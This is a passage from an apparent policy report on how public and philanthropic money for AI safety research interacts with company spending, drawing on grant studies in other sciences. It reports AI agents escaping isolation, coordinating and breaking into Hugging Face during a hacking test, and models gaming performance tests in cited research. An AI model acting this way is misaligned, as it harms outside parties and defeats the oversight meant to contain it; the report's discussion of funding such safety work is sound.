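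Whether public funding crowds out private funding also depends heavily on one organisation, Coefficient. If it concluded that governments were funding the field adequately and cut its 2026 commitments by 8%, the cut would roughly equal the AI Security Institute's planned budget for the year.

### Is it better to have one large donor?

Concentrated funding has made some projects possible. The $160m for Resolution is slightly more than all the other donors on Manifund's list gave in 2025, so they could not have matched it together without stopping all their other funding. A large donor can also employ specialists. Coefficient has 43 staff on AI-focused grant teams, while Manifund estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time person and Schmidt Sciences has two working on AI safety. Coefficient can use that expertise to act quickly, because a typical grant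 now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

The same arrangement means that a mistake by two people can decide what happens to a line of research. Small donors offer some protection. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes early grants by "regrantors", individuals who receive a budget from donors to spend as they see fit. One grant went to an organisation that later tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release and grew to around forty people. But Manifund chose this case as one of its successes, and it acknowledges that the organisation had already received $2m from Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

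Splitting the money among more funds adds less diversity if the same people advise them. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. Such people may be the best judges available, but applicants who fail to convince them may be turned down by two or three funds.

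The money could also stop. The FTX Future Fund, a major donor to the field, collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. The Navigation Fund announced $20m a year for AI safety, but the plan seems never to have been carried out. Coefficient is looking for more donors, but for now much of the field relies on the wealth and continued interest of one couple. A new minister can cancel a public programme, but public and private funding are unlikely to stop at the same time. A government might reasonably fund some work that would have happened anyway in order to reduce the risk of losing both.

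Having more donors would not give outside researchers access to the companies' models. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have the records of how people use their systems, the reports of safety incidents and the data used to fine-tune their models. Outside researchers usually send prompts to a finished model and see only its answers. When a company gives academics more access, it often keeps the right to approve what they publish. Researchers can study the internals of models whose weights are public, but a grant of any size may be useless for a project on a closed model if the developer refuses to cooperate.

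### Are researchers or money scarcer?

For large donors, people seem to be scarcer than money. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, published when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it offered about $40m for technical research over five months and said it had "substantially more" available if the applications were good enough. EA Funds, a charity that runs several grant funds, launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026 because it expected much more philanthropic money to come and thought too few organisations existed to use it.

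These are the views of grantmakers, who see the proposals they reject as well as the ones they fund but may also have high standards. A rough calculation supports them. Assuming a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the 604 people in the 2025 count cost about $300m a year. At that rate, the $1bn that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026 would pay for 2,000 researchers for a year. Some of the money covers several years or goes to training, and large experiments could need much more computing. Even so, the money has probably grown faster than the number of people who can do the work.

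Applicants for small grants, by contrast, face heavy competition. In the first round of grantmaking.ai, a scheme that Manifund hosts, 581 applicants competed for $1m. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but the money covered only 33. A fund for research on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to accept correction, supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of grants to individuals, made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025.

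Part of the explanation is a shortage of people to assess proposals. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced the scheme, attributes the difficulty of funding small projects to a lack of grantmakers. FAR.AI accepts only researchers whom established experts have nominated, because it can't evaluate more. A $30,000 proposal can take nearly as long to judge as a $3m one, so a donor short of staff will tend to favour large grants. A government could help by employing good assessors, unless it hires them from existing funders. Staff do move between funders. Michael Belinsky, who ran Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By 1 November Schmidt had neither named a successor nor announced the winners of two competitions due that summer, though his departure may not be the reason.

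Pay affects where researchers go. Frontier companies can offer shares as well as salaries, and the shares may become very valuable. Non-profits can match the salary if a donor is generous enough, but they have no shares to give. Neither do universities and governments, which usually have to follow pay scales too. The few advertised figures available suggest that pay can vary widely even outside companies. The organisation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered engineers $250,000 to $350,000, while Schmidt Sciences offered $160,000 to visiting fellows in its AI institute. Because these are different jobs, the figures don't show the pay gap for equivalent work.

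Coefficient now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. Higher pay adds research only if it attracts or keeps people, and it may draw them away from universities and government institutes that can't match it. Private funding can therefore make a public programme more expensive or leave it with vacancies.

Displacement, the d in the formula, matters because of this scarcity. A programme that hired 30 researchers entirely from within the field would take about 5% of the 604 in the 2025 count. Coefficient especially wants staff of frontier companies to start their own projects, and some of them will leave safety teams to do so. Their new work may well be more valuable, but losing their old work still reduces the net gain.

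The supply of researchers can grow, however. Open Philanthropy reported that many people had moved into safety from other areas of research in the previous few years, and FAR.AI plans to train more than 20 fellows a year. A new programme is therefore likely to displace the most work soon after it starts, and less as newcomers fill the jobs its hires left. A government that wants results sooner can buy computing time for researchers already in the field, which takes nobody away from other safety work.

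## Which safety research companies would pay for themselves

A company has good commercial reasons to pay for safety research that makes its own product more reliable, but much weaker reasons to pay for research that mainly protects people outside the business or that rivals can copy. Public money for making chatbots more accurate will therefore mostly pay for work that would have happened anyway. Public money for research on rare disasters is more likely to support work that companies wouldn't fund themselves. Companies' published research broadly fits this pattern, with exceptions, though the most useful count stops in July 2024.

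### What a company gains and what it ignores

Suppose a company could spend £10m on a project to stop its AI agents from doing things their users never authorised. Fewer failures would bring the company £6m in extra sales and avoided compensation, and would prevent £15m of harm to people who never bought the product. Rivals who copied the published method would gain another £5m. The project would be worth £26m in total, but the company turns it down because it would get back only £6m. If the company's own gain were £12m, it would go ahead anyway, and a public grant would be deadweight.

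Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company with £50bn causes £500bn of damage, it loses no more than it would in a £50bn accident, so it has no financial reason to prevent the other £450bn of damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this and related arguments to frontier companies and recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI products, so the argument that markets fail here suits Trout's employer, although the start-up didn't fund the article.

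Trout accepts that competition leads companies to fund a lot of safety work. Chatbots still invent facts, including company policies that don't exist. This puts off banks and other cautious customers, and whichever company solves the problem will win their business.

Companies have less commercial reason to pay for research that prevents rare disasters. A customer comparing two models can't tell which is less likely to contribute to a catastrophe years from now, so a company that lowers this risk wins few extra sales. Some frontier companies also lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth, so they have more to fear from falling behind this year than from an unlikely accident later.

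Copying discourages exploratory research the most, because a company must pay for it before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Trout therefore expects companies to keep refining methods they already use, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, and to underfund the search for fundamentally safer ways to build AI.

A shared reputation might make companies more careful. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised that one company's accident could damage them all, and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But they acted only after the accident, and a regulator that could revoke their licences backed the arrangement.

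Trout's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks is weaker than the theory. It includes news reports from 2024 and 2025 of rushed safety tests, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, but the question was about priorities in general, so the answers don't measure how much companies spend.

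### Who pays in a market for AI models

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to work out who would pay for ordinary product safety. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model cuts the agencies' costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The resulting fines and loss of reputation fall directly on the agencies, not the provider.

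The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides whether to add safety training of its own and chooses how much to sell. An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

- a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.
- b is the accident cost that safety training can reduce.
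- n is the provider's safety training, measured in training examples.
- k is the agency's own safety training.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, is how well the provider's general training carries over to the agency's task.
- β is how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases.

An agency adds training until one more example would cost as much as the accidents it prevents. Suppose the agency stops when the total, including the provider's training, reaches 10 units. If the provider's training is worth 6 units to the agency, the agency adds 4. If the provider raises its contribution to 8, the agency adds only 2, and the product is no safer. The product becomes safer only if the provider contributes more than 10.

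The provider invests because agencies will pay more for a safer model, but it receives only part of what they gain. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider £6m and save each of ten agencies £1m. If the provider could recover half of each saving through higher fees, it would earn £5m, which is less than the cost. It therefore doesn't make the improvement, even though the agencies would save £10m in total. The agencies would do better to share the cost, but each negotiates separately.

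Competition gives the agencies one reason to spend more on safety and one to spend less. A safer agency has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each has a reason to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. With two agencies selling close substitutes (0.9 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each aims for about 35% more safety training than they would choose together. But competition also reduces profits, so each agency has less business to protect. Adding an agency can therefore lower total safety when there are only a few. The provider has more reason to invest when there are many agencies, because it can charge all of them for the same improvement.

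Public funders could easily waste money in such a market. While the agencies still pay for some training themselves, a subsidy to them makes the product safer, but a modest subsidy to the provider doesn't, because the agencies cut their spending to match. If the provider already does so much that the agencies do nothing, the subsidy has to go to the provider to have any effect on safety. Higher fines for accidents also increase safety spending, but moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider only raises the fees.

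Tsoy considers only non-catastrophic errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. In the model, companies invest in safety by collecting data and training on it, so they never discover methods that rivals could copy. The model also contains no data on what companies spend. Still, it gives a reason to expect some underinvestment even in product safety, where commercial incentives are strongest.

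### When all firms share a risk

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers a danger that firms create together. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the November 2026 draft gives the author's own views. In Pinter's model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unauthorised task.

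Price changes somewhat limit how much capacity the agents divert. When the agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so the firms want to hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin. Because profit is part of the agents' objective, they then have less reason to divert more.

Pinter then assumes that diversion also raises the chance of a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Firms can expect to keep 95% of their profits if there is a 10% chance of losing half of output, but only 80% if the chance rises to 40%. The agents' reward for useful work shrinks accordingly, but their score from gaming tests doesn't, so they divert more capacity, which raises the risk again. The same economy can therefore settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot.

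To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible values. Their central answers implied little diversion and little effect from the shared risk. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, since the values are AI systems' guesses about AI systems.

Tsoy and Pinter give firms different reasons to care about safety. In Tsoy's market, firms pay for accidents in their own products. In Pinter's, firms lose the work their agents fail to do. Each firm is too small to affect the common risk, so it ignores its own contribution to that risk and would pay to check its agents only up to the value of its own lost work.

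However, more checking doesn't always help. If all the firms in Pinter's model check their agents more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can make people better off, but no firm has a reason to start it alone.

### What three companies published up to July 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites and a large archive of research papers for work published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. Strauss and colleagues' count of 383 company papers is much higher because it covers five companies and a longer period, and uses a broader definition of safety.

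Delaney and colleagues put each paper in one category. They then asked whether work in that category would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Research area | What researchers do | Papers | Commercial incentive in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, or on other models' | 31 | Strong: more helpful chatbots |
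| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what a model's internal computations mean | 19 | Indirect: better understanding, easier hiring |
| Robustness | Make models cope with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Strong: use in riskier settings |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | Strong: regulation and reputation |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | Weak until products show the problem |
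| Honesty | Make models report what they have learned accurately | 3 | Strong: more reliable answers |
| Safety by design | Look for fundamentally safer kinds of AI | 2 | Weak: distant results |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Moderate: privacy law, fewer leaks |
| Model organisms | Build small models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 1 | Weak: bad publicity, possible liability |
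| Multi-agent safety | Study risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Mixed: useful, but blame is unclear |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 | Weak: little publicity value |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, and three of the four have a strong commercial use. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Even in that category, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer nearly ready methods to speculative ones, such as having two models argue in front of a human judge.

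Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well. Anthropic wrote most of the papers in that category, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than profit does. Anthropic researchers also pioneered model organisms, although such work can embarrass a company and be used against it in court. Some companies evidently fund research for reasons other than profit, but outsiders can't easily predict how long they will continue.

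A low count doesn't prove that companies neglect a topic. They keep some robustness research secret so that attackers can't use it, and the search missed some relevant work. For example, Google DeepMind had published tests of how AI systems cooperate, but these fell outside the search criteria.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, but expected more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

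### What has changed since

Control had no company papers in the 2024 count, but *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach by 2025. Redwood Research had developed it with money from several philanthropic funders. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed it was promising. A funder looking only at companies' interest in 2025 might have concluded that control needed no outside money, even though outside money had paid for the work that attracted the companies.

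Anthropic researchers have continued to study misbehaving models. Pinter cites a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that game their tests instead of solving the problem. O'Brien and colleagues report that Anthropic also proposed a way to forecast how models will fail once they are in wide use. These examples show that companies have moved into subjects with little immediate commercial value, but there are too few of them to show how much the overall balance has changed.

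Multi-agent safety became a practical problem for OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect such risks partly because nobody would know whom to blame. But all of these agents belonged to OpenAI, so it has a strong reason to study how its own agents interact. Companies still have less reason to study failures between their own agents and another company's.

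Governments have done more than companies to support research on safety by design. The UK funds the Safeguarded AI programme, and Canada and Germany have promised money to LawZero. A new public grant may therefore overlap with existing public funding, even if companies still neglect the subject.

### What experts would fund with $10m

O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers which subjects most needed money. They invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 replied, about half of them from universities. Respondents rated the subjects they had expertise in, from a list of 105.

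They scored each subject from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first, on importance, was that solving the subject's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10bn of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10m in extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each subject's two averages to get a score out of 25.

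| Subject | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
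| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding abilities that earlier tests missed | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The order of the top subjects means little because so few people rated each one. If one of the three people who gave the top subject 5 for importance had given it 3, it would have fallen to sixth. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields. The general preference for testing and monitoring over theory is better supported, since it appears across many subjects, including the one with 16 raters.

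Respondents thought some security problems were important but too big for $10m. Controlling who can use a model and how they interact with it scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, scored 4.50 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger public programmes for such problems. But companies have their own reasons to protect weights, which are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors. Public money would add most where a theft would do much more harm to the public than to the company.

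The survey asked what an extra $10m would achieve, but not whether someone else was about to spend it. A subject can therefore score highly even if a public grant would add little. Tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, dominate the top of the list although frontier companies already work on them. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless consider these tests underfunded. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured the subjects aimed at anticipating dangerous capabilities said the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent.

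### Will companies fund whatever matters?

As AI products act more independently, safety research becomes more valuable to the companies that sell them. An agent that breaks into other firms' computers is a bad product as well as a danger to the public. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was evidently willing to delay its own models to prevent a repeat.

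But a pause doesn't itself produce research, and a company reacting to an accident will tend to study that kind of accident. This is a reasonable way to learn from accidents small enough to recover from, but a poor way to prepare for a disaster that must not happen even once, which is the kind of risk the market argument predicts companies will neglect most. The companies' recent gifts of money and computing power to outside researchers may help, but they are small compared with the cost of training frontier models, and companies can stop giving.

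Even when a company does the right research, it may keep the results to itself, and other developers then sell models without the protection. A grant that requires publication can still help in such cases.

A company wants tests of its own models that it can point to as proof of safety, but it also benefits if those tests are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues point out that paying an outside tester only partly solves this problem, because the tester may go easy on the company to keep its business. They conclude that governments and philanthropists should support testing no matter how much companies already spend on it. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can investigate a company's failures in some detail. But outside researchers need access to the models, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to provide it before release, for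 example through tax incentives.

A government that wants to fund what industry neglects, as the US government says it does through AI Forge, therefore needs to look at more than the subject of a proposal. Suppose it gives £10m to projects, companies would have funded 80% of that work, and they put only a tenth of the money they save into other safety research. The grant then adds £2.8m of research before displacement, compared with £9.2m in the earlier example, where a specialist donor would have funded the same share. The government could add more within the same subject by paying, for instance, for a test whose designers don't depend on the company for work, or for an open version of a method that companies use only in private.

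## What grant studies in other sciences found

Economists have measured what research grants add in medicine, energy and agriculture, and the effect depends largely on how easily applicants can find money elsewhere. Established US health researchers who applied for a large grant and didn't get it published almost as much as those who did. But a small first grant nearly doubled a young energy firm's chance of raising venture capital, the money investors give start-ups in return for shares. When federal money for university research fell, private funders replaced some of it, but researchers still published less. AI safety differs from all these fields because it has one dominant donor, companies pay very high salaries, and experiments can need a lot of computing power.

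### How a cut-off shows what the grant did

A regression discontinuity study separates the effect of a grant from the quality of the team by comparing applicants on either side of the funding line. In a hypothetical example, a funder supports every team that scores at least 70 out of 100.

| Score | Grant | Papers per team over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | No | 8.0 |
| 69 | No | 11.0 |
| 70 | Yes | 12.2 |
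| 84 | Yes | 15.0 |

Teams that score 84 points publish seven more papers than teams that score 54, but most of that gap is not due to the grant. On either side of the funding cutoff, each extra point is associated with about 0.2 more papers. Across the cutoff, from 69 to 70 points, output rises by 1.2 papers. Team quality accounts for 0.2 of that rise, which leaves one paper as the effect of the grant.

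Officials sometimes depart from the ranking. Suppose they fund 90% of the teams with 70 points and 10% of the teams with 69. The jump between the two groups is then only 0.8 papers, because some teams below the line have grants and some above it don't. Dividing that jump by the difference in the groups' chances of a grant, which is also 0.8, gives one paper per grant again. Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate.

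If grants have only a small effect on the number of papers teams publish, the result is hard to interpret without knowing what other income the rejected teams had. Other funders may have paid for their projects, which would mean that p, the share of public money going to projects that someone else would have funded, is high. Or the teams may have lacked ideas or staff rather than money, so the grant added little even though nobody else would have paid.

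### Health researchers who missed a grant

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, examined all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A grant of about $1.7m led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. These figures imply that a similar researcher without the grant published about 14 papers in those five years. A simple comparison and instrumental variables gave much the same result.

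Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that researchers compete for money from many sources, so those who fail to get an NIH grant find support elsewhere. Suppose the grant paid for a third of a winner's 15 papers. If nobody had replaced the money, a rejected researcher would have published five fewer papers. The actual difference was one, so on that assumption about 80% of the work went ahead anyway, and p would be 0.8 if other funders paid for all of it. But the researchers may have done some of it with their existing grants, which would make p lower. Jacob and Lefgren could not see all the other money these researchers received, and they warn that funding as a whole matters more than their estimate for a single grant suggests.

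The effect on the whole field could also be much larger than 7%, because the comparison leaves out other teams that charities could fund with money freed by NIH grants. The study therefore provides some evidence about p but none about r, the share of freed money that stays in the field.

In AI safety, p probably varies more between projects, because it depends so much on whether Coefficient Giving likes the team. A study of British alignment grants could therefore find a small average effect even if the grants were decisive for some teams. A small effect on the winners also wouldn't show that the grants had added little to the field, because r is probably high for Coefficient.

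### First grants to young energy firms

The US Department of Energy gives small firms research grants in two phases, and its officials rank the applicants in each competition. The data cover two programmes, one on energy efficiency and renewable energy and the other on fossil fuels, from 1995 to 2013 (Howell 2019). In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) compared firms on either side of the funding line and found that a first-phase grant raised the chance of later venture capital from 10% to 19%.

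These percentages give a rough value for q, the share of partners' money that would have come anyway. Of 100 firms with grants, 19 raise venture capital, but 10 of them would have done so without the grant. If the deals are of similar size, q is about 53%. An agency that claimed credit for all 19 would overstate its effect by a factor of about two.

The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also reports large gains in patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money, as expected if those firms had no other way to pay for the work. Howell argues that the firms used the money to build prototypes, and thinks it unlikely that the grants helped by signaling the firms' quality to investors.

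European evidence supports that view. *The effects of R&D grants*, by Santoleri et al., studied a European scheme for small firms that gave some applicants a "quality stamp" but no money. Firms that received grants did better afterwards, but those that received only the stamp did not. In AI safety, the 58 projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but couldn't fund in effect received the same kind of stamp. An endorsement may help them more than it helped the European firms, because donors with too few staff to assess small projects have more reason to rely on someone else's judgement.

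Howell's results for the larger second-phase grants were much weaker. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, weighted by citations. Almost 40% of first-phase winners didn't apply for the second phase, and Howell found signs that those who did apply were the weaker firms. If the best firms already have investors, the agency has to choose among firms that investors passed over.

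Something similar could happen in AI safety, with Coefficient in the place of the investors. A government's first grant to an unknown team could pay for the early results that Coefficient's staff need to judge it, and Coefficient might then pay for the expansion. In that case, public money would add most at the start. But the energy grants were small, about $150,000 in the later years, and that could pay for a prototype. A safety team that needs to train a large model may not be able to produce a convincing result with so little.

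Comparing grant winners with losers also misses benefits to other firms. Cohen et al. (2026) argue in *America's Seed Fund* that the Department of Energy's small-firm projects can prompt other firms in related fields to develop complementary innovations. A grant for an open testing tool could help other safety teams in the same way, whether or not the team that built it later raised money.

### Health research and company patents

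In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) compared whole areas of medical research rather than individual applicants, using a quirk in how the NIH picks projects. Committees of scientists score the proposals in their own specialism, but separate institutes, mostly organised by disease, hand out the money according to how each proposal ranks within its committee. A diabetes proposal can therefore win funding when an equally good heart disease proposal doesn't, because its committee saw fewer strong proposals. Heart disease research then gets less money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

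Azoulay and colleagues traced links from grants to scientific papers and from papers to patents held by drug and biotechnology firms. They found that an extra $10m of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents, or about one for every $4.3m. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), NBER's summary of their working paper, gives 3.1 patents, so the estimate evidently changed between versions.

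Studying whole areas largely avoids the problem of freed money. If an NIH grant lets a charity support another heart disease team, any patents based on that team's work count towards the result. The estimate also includes the reaction of firms, which could have cut their own research because the government was doing it for them. The net increase in patents is some evidence that they didn't cut enough to cancel the benefit. This evidence bears on the whole sum inside the square brackets of the additionality formula, and on crowding in by outsiders, which the formula leaves out.

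Frontier companies also build on outside research, as shown by Google DeepMind's interest in Redwood Research's work on control. But patents are a poor measure of what safety research achieves. A company can adopt a published method for monitoring its agents without patenting anything, and if it keeps the details secret, outsiders may never learn that the grant behind the method mattered. There are also too few public grants for safety research so far to compare dozens of research areas this way.

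### When public money falls

A cut in public funding shows directly how much of the work other funders will take over. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues looked for narrow fields in which US federal funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. They think budget politics, rather than a loss of faith in the science, caused most of these cuts, because the money came back. They found 61 such fields and compared them with 210 that had no large cut. Their data come from 22 universities, cover 2001 to 2017, and include about 1,300 people in the affected fields and 16,700 in the others.

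The analysis used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among researchers affected by the cut with the change among those who weren't. If the affected researchers went from 10 papers to 8 while the others went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of the cut would be a loss of 3 papers.

| Outcome for affected researchers | Estimated effect of the cut |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | −14% |
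| Private funding, in fields that had some | +29% |
| Publications | −15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | −80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | roughly doubled |

Private sources supplied about 13% of the average researcher's money, so a 29% increase in private funding equals about 4% of total funding. Without that increase, total funding would have fallen by about 18% instead of 14%, so private funders replaced roughly a fifth of the lost money. This suggests a p of about 0.2, far below the 0.8 in the illustration for health grants. The calculation is crude, since the 29% applies only to fields that already had some private funding. The two studies also measure different things. A single rejected researcher can take money that would have gone to a colleague, but a whole field can't make up its losses that way.

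The lost publications tended to be more basic and more often cited, while the additional patents were less cited and more often belonged to private firms. Over 40% of the patents owned by private firms belonged to the company that funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected if funders and patents were matched at random. Contracts between companies and universities usually give the company broad rights over the results, while federal grants generally let researchers publish or commercialise their work freely.

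The start-up and patent results are large in percentage terms but involve few researchers. In an average year, about 2.3 in every 1,000 researchers founded a high-tech firm, and about the same number were inventors on a patent. The estimates imply a drop to about 0.5 founders per 1,000 researchers and a rise to nearly five inventors. The publication data cover only biomedicine, so the publication results may not hold for computer science.

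One of the examples in Babina and colleagues' paper comes from computer science. In 2004 the US government cut the defence research agency DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214m to $123m, partly because companies were paying for more university research. A minister could use the same argument to cut AI safety grants. If a frontier company took over the work, p would be high, but the company might keep the results to itself. A philanthropic donor with no product to sell would have less reason to withhold them. Babina and colleagues count companies and non-profits together as private funders, so their results can't be used to measure how much this difference matters.

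Researchers with no recent grant at the time of the cut suffered most, because they needed new money soonest. Their funding stayed lower even after the field's budget recovered. A young field with many people on short grants could therefore lose researchers permanently after a brief funding interruption, particularly when companies offer much higher pay.

Public investment in research can have effects that last long after the funding ends. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a survey of research policy, describes work by Schweiger and colleagues on the Soviet Union's "Science Cities", towns that the state built up around research. Long after the special funding stopped, these towns had more patents and more highly skilled workers than similar towns. But the state had spent decades building laboratories there, while most public programmes in AI safety are only a few years old.

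In 2025 the US government terminated thousands of research grants early. This was a harsher change than most of those Babina and colleagues studied, because teams lost money for projects already under way. Tracing which of these projects found another funder, and how soon, would give a direct estimate of p. But early results will be hard to interpret. Officials chose many of the grants by subject, so it is difficult to find similar projects that kept their funding. Courts later restored some grants, and teams that expected this may have waited instead of looking for other money. Papers also take so long to appear that early publication counts mostly reflect work done before the terminations.

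### Does public money replace private spending?

In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (2000) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies and called the findings "ambivalent". They also criticised the studies for being vague about which experiment they were meant to imitate. For example, subsidising one firm but not its rivals can affect private spending differently from raising a whole country's research budget.

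Later work is more favourable to public funding. Fornaro cites a 2014 survey by Zúñiga-Vicente and colleagues in which about 60% of studies found that public support increased private research spending. A 2015 review by Becker found that older studies tended to report crowding out and newer ones crowding in. But counts of studies give little information about the size of the effect. Dimos and colleagues combined 52 studies in 2016 and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often. They rejected crowding out but found that private spending responded only weakly to public support.

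Most of this evidence concerns firms that receive subsidies for their own research, so it is more relevant to companies that join a public programme than to grants for universities and non-profits. Fornaro's survey includes a Brazilian case that is more like setting up a new government institute. From the 1970s Brazil set up public centres for agricultural research, and Akerman and colleagues (2025) found that the centres produced more work on local soils and crops without crowding out research elsewhere. Brazilian farming had problems that foreign research didn't address, much as companies have little interest in some safety questions.

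Evidence from defence research, another field with a dominant public interest, is mixed. Calò, Kramer and Tomasone (2025), in *The Impact of Public Defence R&D Spending on Private R&D Spending*, found signs that public spending increased private spending across EU and other wealthy countries between 1981 and 2023. However, Fornaro cites American work by Fieldhouse and Mertens, who found that civilian public research raised productivity only after more than eight years and that defence research had no similar effect. Extra private spending evidently doesn't guarantee the result a government wants. Eight years is also a long wait in AI, where a finding may matter only for the next few generations of models.

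*Relationship between public and private investment in R&D*, a 2015 report from BIS, then the UK's business department, estimated that a 1% rise in public research spending crowds in 0.48% to 0.68% more private spending. That is £1.13 to £1.60 of private money for each extra public pound. The report counts charities and overseas funders as private.

To convert these percentages into pounds, we multiply them by the ratio of private to public spending, which these figures imply was about 2.4 across British research. On the narrow count for 2025, AI safety donors gave about four times as much as the UK's AI Security Institute planned to spend, so the same percentages would imply between £1.95 and £2.76 of donor money for each public pound. On the 2026 figures, before the new public promises, they would imply between £6 and £8.60. It is hard to believe that a public pound came to attract three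 times as much donor money within a year. Coefficient's giving rose for its own reasons, so national percentages are almost useless for predicting how one large donor will react.

DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) uses a higher figure of £2 of private money in the long run for each £1 of public money, which comes from a 2020 study by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The same study estimated £1.60 for wealthy countries in general. Another British study put the figure at £3 to £4, but DSIT is keeping the £2 figure until it has better long-term data. DSIT assumes the private money arrives over 15 years.

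From this and other evidence, DSIT concludes that £1 of public spending on civil research brings £8 of net economic benefit over 60 years, including gains to firms that never received public money. DSIT mentions the AI Security Institute's work on the safeguards of leading models as a benefit that the £8 doesn't include. It tells officials not to apply the average to individual programmes, because returns vary so much between them. The figure therefore can't be used to argue for or against the institute's funding.

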